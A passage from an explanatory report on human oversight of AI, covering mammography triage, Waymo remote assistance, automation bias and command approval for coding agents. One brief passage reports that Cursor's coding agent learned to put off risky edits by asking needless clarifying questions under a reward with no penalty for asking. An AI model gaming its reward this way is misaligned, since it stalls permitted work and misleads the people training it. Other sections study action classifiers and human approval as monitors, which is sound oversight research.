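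The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Together, the two kinds total 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Part of the difference is probably cancers in the control group that its next screening will find. Some of the extra cancers in the AI group might never have caused harm, which would make them overdiagnoses, and part of the difference may be chance. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and each group had three low-grade ductal cancers in situ, the type most likely to be overdiagnosed.

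The trial shows that second readings of well-chosen cases can replace routine second readings, in real screening and with two years of follow-up. It doesn't isolate the effect of the handover rule, because the radiologists also had the AI's scores and marks. Nor does it show how much the radiologists improved on the AI alone, because no group went without them. They were clearly more selective than the AI, though. It rated 7.2% of mammograms as high risk, but they called back only 2.1% of the women. They were instructed to call back the roughly 1% with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, and they called back only 39% of that group.

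All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI support in screening.

### When the answers return to the model

In the Swedish trial, the second radiologist's opinion settled one woman's case. A person's answer can also become a training example, so that the model needs less help with similar cases later. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, built such a loop for the cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique:

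1. The model labels a new batch of pictures and calculates its confidence in each label.
2. People label the pictures on which its confidence is low.
3. The system accepts the confident labels without a check.
4. The model trains again on both sets of labels, and the loop restarts with the next batch.

The researchers trained a model on 26 categories of picture, then updated it with a second batch covering 41 categories. People labelled 21.3% of the new training pictures. On separate test pictures, the updated model's accuracy, averaged over the categories, was 77.2%, compared with 69.2% for the same method without the human labels. Ordinary retraining, with human labels for every picture, reached 75.8%.

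The model was then confident about 78.7% of 623,333 later pictures from the same cameras. Two experts checked a random 1,000 of those confident labels and found that 88.6% were right. At that rate, about 56,000 of the 490,000 labels the system accepted were wrong.

The main weakness of any handover based on confidence is that people never receive the errors the model is confident about. In the camera-trap loop, the next round of training would also start by treating these errors as correct answers. The method revises the machine's labels as it retrains, which may remove some of the errors but could also reinforce a consistent mistake.

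A good coverage-risk curve does not protect against unfamiliar cases. In the first round, Miao and colleagues compared their confidence measure with the standard one, the probability the model gives to its top answer. On familiar species, the confident labels were about equally accurate, at 91.1% and 91.5%, so a developer who tested only on those species would have seen no reason to prefer either measure. But the new measure flagged 90.1% of the pictures from left-out categories, while the standard one flagged only 59.3%.

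Even the better figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used other pictures from the same left-out categories to train the model to be unsure about them. The second batch included 15 categories that had not appeared before, and the model flagged 75.7% of their pictures. Among the later pictures, it flagged 20 of 24 African wild dogs and 4 of 5 leopards, two species that had recently returned to the park.

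Operators can detect this problem by checking a random sample of the model's confident answers. If the estimated error rate is 4% and the true rate is 12%, checking 500 answers should turn up about 60 errors instead of 20, and the operator can then correct the threshold. Miao and colleagues recommend repeating their expert check with each new batch. The checkers need to be accurate, since Miao and Liu report that in many of the model's apparent errors, the model was right and the students and volunteers had chosen the wrong label. Random checks are much less likely to find rare errors. If one confident answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

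### Do language models ask at the right time?

Language models can ask for help in words, but they need a signal to do so before they make a mistake. Training on human preferences can make a model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether it is right. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure confidence or refusals to answer, which only indirectly show whether a model would ask for help at the right time.

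Some newer models decline to answer more often. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the short factual questions, but 54% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 76% for the older o4-mini. The questions are hard, so this error rate won't carry over to ordinary use, but it is far above the 7% threshold in the earlier example.

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that withholds a model's answer when its two attempts at a question disagree. Such a disagreement could also trigger a handover to a person. The person would sometimes be asked unnecessarily, because the model had a right answer, and an error that the model made both times would still get through.

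Among the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, calibration improved more consistently than discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. For deferral, poor discrimination is harder to correct than poor calibration. Suppose an agent reports a 4% chance of failure on a group of tasks and fails on 12%. If each task has a 12% chance of failure, the operator can correct the number and hand them all over. But 72% of the tasks might instead have a 1% chance of failure, and the other 28% a 40% chance. Handing over only the risky tasks would then cost about 2.7 per task, against 7 for handing over everything, but the operator can't tell which ones are risky because the agent gives both kinds the same score. The researchers also asked for the agents' confidence after each task, when a wrong refund would already have gone out.

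A model that often asks questions doesn't necessarily have good judgement either. Cursor's coding agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions under a reward that, in effect, gave no penalty for asking.

Cursor's Tab feature is a more encouraging case, because its reward penalizes wrong suggestions. When it shows nothing, the programmer writes the line, which amounts to a handover. After training, it made fewer suggestions and users accepted a larger share of them. But programmers accept or reject its suggestions within moments, and an agent that works for hours doesn't get feedback that quickly. A direct test of such agents would remove a necessary detail from some tasks, leave others complete, penalize every question, and compare how often the agent asks in each case.

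## Remote human help for driverless vehicles

When a driverless car's software meets an ambiguous situation in traffic, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to someone in an operations centre, who gives advice but does not drive. Companies call this remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance at the driverless-truck company Aurora to the advice dispatchers give human drivers.

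A radiologist can read doubtful X-rays one after another, but a car waiting for remote help may be blocking a junction. One pool of staff also serves a whole fleet, so the value of the help depends on how many cars need it at once.

### How a Waymo car gets advice

Waymo described its system in February 2026 in a reply to US Senator Edward Markey. It works in four steps:

1. The car's software sends a request when more context might help, sometimes even though it could proceed confidently.
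2. The system passes the request to a free agent who is certified for that kind of task.
3. The agent answers. Tasks range from checking whether the car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The software decides whether to use the answer, and the agent returns to the pool.

Agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them for problems. They answer within seconds on average, and the software stays in control of the car in the meantime. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The software can also reject an agent's suggestion or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

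Zoox's remote agents see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and they also see what the software plans to do. At Motional, the car stops and proposes a plan, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, and about 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. If every answer took 30 seconds, an agent working without a pause could give 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate must be lower, but these figures don't show by how much.

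Waymo gave the same number of agents at a San Francisco hearing in March, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and does not seem to have published a newer figure. The fleet has grown since then. A June recall covered 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the October fleet total at 4,000 to 4,500.

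About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A US team handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo retrains agents every six months and immediately suspends the certification of anyone who makes a mistake until they complete more training. It measures how often agents are right and how long they take, but has not published either figure.

### What seven companies told a senator

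Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote help, how often that help changes the vehicle's plan, and whether staff ever drive them remotely. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
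| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is stationary and other options have failed. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

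Markey's office worries about the delays and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. No comparable research exists for remote assistance, where the delay should matter less. If a stationary car sends a question, the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene anyway, and the software can check the path again before the car moves.

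All seven companies refused to say how often staff help. Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial because the software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility argued that companies measure assistance differently, so their figures could mislead. That is a reasonable objection to ranking companies, since one company's "request" might be a routine confirmation and another's a car stuck in the road. But a shared definition would solve the problem, and California already defines serious cases as stops of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

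Motional reported one trend, a fall in the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles, from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. It attributes this to better lane changes and avoidance. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, the total would have dropped by almost 90%, but other requests may have increased. Motional also says that plans its agents review can become training data, as the laundry robots' remote corrections do.

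### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

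Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals went dark as early as noon during a power outage, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day outside the areas still without power.

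Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met California's two-minute definition. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve them by hand after the rest. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to have confused stops with cars when it reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

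A small share of stops still did considerable harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

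### How a backlog grows

A pool of agents can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That is 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 agents busy. If each vehicle sends four requests an hour, the fleet needs 100 agents. If only 70 are on duty, they can answer 8,400 requests an hour while 12,000 arrive. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new request waits more than four minutes for an agent.

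If requests kept arriving at that rate, the queue would grow without limit. The queue levels off if waiting cars stop and send no further requests, but much of the fleet is then stationary. If every car drives for 15 minutes between requests, 70 agents can keep only 2,100 cars moving. The other 900 are stationary at any moment, and each stop lasts over six minutes.

Capacity would meet demand with 30 more agents, with answers that took 21 seconds instead of 30, or with 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour instead of 4. Short queues would still form whenever several requests arrived together.

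In a blackout, requests arrive together because the outage affects every car in the area. A company that staffs for an average day will therefore have too few agents when the cars most need them. In its simplest form, the deferral rule assigns the same penalty to every question, but in an overloaded queue each question also delays the cars behind it. Waymo says it adopted its confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and has been adjusting them to its current scale.

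The number of agents may not fully explain the San Francisco backlog, however. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have finished the work, about 58 hours in total, in 50 minutes, but the cars made those crossings over several hours. Perhaps answers took much longer than 30 seconds, cars sent repeated requests, or few agents were free and certified for the task. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how many agents were on duty that day, so it is impossible to tell.

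Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies may have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival could waste time giving a car permission to go when it has no room to move.

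Smith, a law professor, also raises a more basic objection. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane until someone answers, where a human driver would not, it arguably should not count as fully self-driving within its area. Smith thinks the car should keep moving safely or get out of the way while it waits.

Waymo responded mainly by having its cars ask for help less often. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context at dark signals, and an alert warns staff when requests about such signals spike. In the illustrative fleet, halving the requests from four an hour to two would halve the agents needed, from 100 to 50. But Waymo doesn't say how often an agent's answer had kept a car from crossing at the wrong moment, so it is unknown how asking less affects safety.

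### A wrong answer beside a school bus

Even a prompt answer can make things worse. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

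The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer.

Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this case casts doubt on that. The ability to reject advice probably protects better against collisions than against misread situations. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the software can check the path against its sensor data and reject it. But if the software needs an agent to tell it whether a bus's signals are active, its own reading is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling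 the answer.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against using staff in the Philippines. Waymo's US connections are faster than its overseas ones.

A wrong "Yes" would have briefly delayed an empty car, whereas the wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was picking up children. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "No" to this question, much as the Swedish screening trial kept two radiologists for the highest-risk mammograms. That would add work for the agents, though school buses are a small part of traffic.

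Remote agents seem to have played no part in most of the earlier cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a bus in September 2025, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side, near students who were getting off. It mentions no remote agent. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August update had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and moved it to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had finished installing a fix on 17 November.

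The fix did not end the problem. Austin's school district counted at least 19 illegal passings of stopped school buses before the recall, including five in November after an earlier update (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

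In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, but until it reports, nobody outside Waymo can say how many resulted from an agent's wrong answer and how many from the software.

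### Crash rates measure the car and its helpers together

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. This finding comes from Waymo's comparison of 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
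| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

*The counts include crashes that were other drivers' fault.*

Waymo's vehicles had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The human rates come from police reports, leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raised the human rate for all injuries to allow for unreported crashes, but not the other two rates. The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

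*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a large difference. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but that result means very little because, at Waymo's overall rate, the 555,000 miles studied there would produce less than one crash on average. Other companies did not publish enough mileage data for a comparison.

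These are some of the strongest field results for any system with human help, but they measure the whole service, since agents were available throughout and neither study has a comparison group without them. Most of the benefit probably comes from the software, because Waymo says agents play no part in avoiding collisions in real time. Agents still influence when a car moves and which way it goes, so they could prevent some crashes and cause others. For example, about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and the published totals don't show whether any of those cars had stopped to wait for an agent's answer.

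Crash rates also leave out failures that cause no crash, such as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco and the car that drove past the bus in Austin.

Waymo could measure how much its agents contribute without changing how its cars drive. When the software resolves a request before the agent answers, the agent could sometimes finish answering anyway, and reviewers with more time could use the recordings to judge which was right. These would tend to be the easier requests, so the reviewers would also need to check a sample of those in which the car waited for an answer and followed it. Waymo could then use the error rates of the software and the agents on each kind of request to decide which requests its cars should stop sending and which need a second opinion.

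## People who check or approve AI output

Waymo's remote agents answer only the questions a car sends them. In many other settings, a person checks every output. For example, a doctor reads the software's diagnosis before treating a patient, or a programmer approves each command before a coding agent runs it. These checks reduce errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors leaves 20. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 errors, so the total falls only from 50 to 39. In general, review reduces the number of errors when

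*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns.

| Model's errors per 1,000 | Left after review | Added by the reviewer | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 32 | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 28 |

*The same reviewer (c = 60%, f = 2%) with four models.*

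This reviewer corrects as many errors as they introduce when the model is wrong about 3.2% of the time. If the model is more accurate than that, the same reviewer working just as carefully makes the results worse. However, the formula treats all errors alike, and preventing one disaster may outweigh introducing a dozen trivial mistakes.

### People and AI together, on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most of the evidence is about something close to review.

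The analysis, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person or the AI alone. That shortfall was 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. On creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, combinations scored 0.19 higher than the better of the two, but only 34 results covered such tasks, so the difference could be chance.

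It mattered more who was better at the start. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

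Involving people raised the number of errors from 270 to 310 per 1,000 hotel reviews, but cut it from 270 to 100 per 1,000 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

These averages combine very different experiments, mostly run on researchers' own platforms, and the AI systems in them are now old. Comparing against "whichever was better" is also a strict test, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better on its patients.

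Later medical trials mostly follow the same pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors written cases based on real patients. Doctors who used conventional resources scored 75%, and those who worked with a customised GPT-4 scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in the results section and 90% in the abstract, and neither combination's score differed significantly from that of GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two earlier trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, on decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

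Doctors can lose the benefit of AI help by trusting it too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though the same faint shadow on an X-ray may have prompted both.

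A trial with pathologists shows that people checking AI output can give a wrong answer even when the AI is right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings. In 477 of them, the pathologist changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, a clear gain over working alone. But the counts imply that 460 assisted diagnoses were still wrong, while the model's own prediction was wrong in only 120 readings. In at least 340 readings, therefore, the pathologist gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the model's correct one.

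### When the AI is wrong

The opposite mistake is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow wrong advice.

Researchers measure this by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms for signs of cancer. The AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong on 12 of them. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results show how strongly advice can sway radiologists, but not how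 often it does so in a clinic, because a real product that erred on 30% of mammograms would soon lose its users' trust.

Doctors trained in AI literacy can still be misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose version of ChatGPT contained planted errors scored significantly lower than the others. Explanations are a weak remedy too. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also covers, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice.

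Receiving advice may matter more than where it comes from. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as AI output. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever the label. Fluency can add to the problem, as with the wrong chatbot answers that persuaded raters.

With more realistic error rates, the harm is smaller. In the lung trial, pathologists agreed with 93 of the model's 120 wrong predictions. They had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those cases and right in the other 12, a small loss compared with the 477 corrections. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that AI help improved performance overall, but with an automation bias rate of 7%, where automation bias means that wrong advice overturned a pathologist's own correct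 assessment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to worsen their effect on performance.

Employers can't reliably pick good reviewers by seniority. Experience gave some protection in the mammogram experiment, and more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. But *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that AI help affected individuals very differently. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. To find out, a hospital would have to test its own radiologists, with and without the software, on cases with known answers.

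### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A reviewer has to be able to do the job without the AI, at least well enough to notice its mistakes. If the reviewer in the first example corrected 40% of the errors instead of 60%, the total after review would be 49, almost the same as with no review.

In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of such a decline among doctors. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps in the bowel. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.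 The share that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but nobody had randomly assigned doctors to use the software, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies almost doubled. There are no data on how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest rates at the start fell most, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

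Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They found no significant loss or gain of skill after the AI was removed.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, same period | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
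| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

*Share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma (Poland) or at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (Norway).*

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their study also has weaknesses, since some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and trainees improve with time anyway. Results also varied between doctors. With AI, one experienced doctor's rate fell from 28.6% to 20.5% and another's rose from 14.3% to 22.0%.

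If the Polish decline is real, a trial run in those three months would have overstated the software's benefit. It would have shown detection rising from 22.4% to 25.3% with AI, but the rate with AI was still lower, though not significantly, than the doctors' earlier unaided rate of 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline may account for some of the benefit reported in published trials.

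### Approving an agent's commands

Doctors review one diagnosis at a time, but a programmer supervising a coding agent may face hundreds of small decisions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

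Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The classifier also stopped most of the commands that people stopped. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding a person after the classifier to approve every command would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

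Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing many harmless ones. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click through without reading reach the fiftieth request sooner.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. Data from real use give weaker support for the same conclusion. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells the product and does not report how often the automated check blocked safe commands.

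Many Claude Code users no longer approve each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But the study didn't measure the errors that users missed, so it can't show whether watching works better than approving.

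People also supervise AI less on complex tasks, where supervision is harder. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude itself made these classifications, without access to any later checks.

### Changes to the check

A common proposal is for people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested the order directly and found no significant difference in the total score, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because the AI was usually right, so following it helped. The reversals in *Stuck on Suggestions* also show that people may abandon a judgement they have written down.

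When doctors record their opinion first, the AI can review it. When the doctors in this arm of the trial saw GPT-4's response to their answers, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. However, GPT-4's opinion was less independent than intended. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so.

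Another option is to collect the person's and the AI's opinions separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so that neither influences the other. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes doing this with more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because the two made different kinds of error. However, this method requires a person to diagnose every case without the AI's help.

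AI advice can also come with a warning about its reliability. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians and six cases, planting errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Part of the gain may come from the extra information in the three models' ratings, and not only from physicians paying more attention. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

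The larger change is to send people fewer cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to weigh the AI's predictions correctly, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. In the Swedish mammography trial, which made a less drastic change, a second radiologist read only the scans with high-risk scores. Anthropic's automated check similarly lets actions go ahead without the user's approval if the classifier judges them safe. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Users see far fewer requests with this check, but Anthropic has not published how well they judge the ones they still see.

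### Review as a way to assign responsibility

Some researchers defend human review because it can make someone accountable. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that when an autonomous agent does harm, it is hard to say whether the developer, the company using it or the algorithm is at fault. A person who supervises the agent can often take that responsibility. An organisation might reasonably want a reviewer for this reason even if the reviewer corrects no more errors than they add, because a patient or customer then has someone who must explain the decision and can reverse it.

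But naming a responsible person does not give them a real chance to prevent the harm. A programmer who approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones is formally responsible for a decision that 95% of the testers in the same position also got wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so responsibility may make people more careful, but it doesn't give them more time to read what they are approving. Zou and colleagues themselves complain that evaluations of these systems often ignore the burden on the people involved.

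An employer who wants review to serve both purposes could plant known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did, and measure how many each reviewer catches. It could then use that catch rate to limit the number of cases per person. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and these changes are few enough for someone to read properly.

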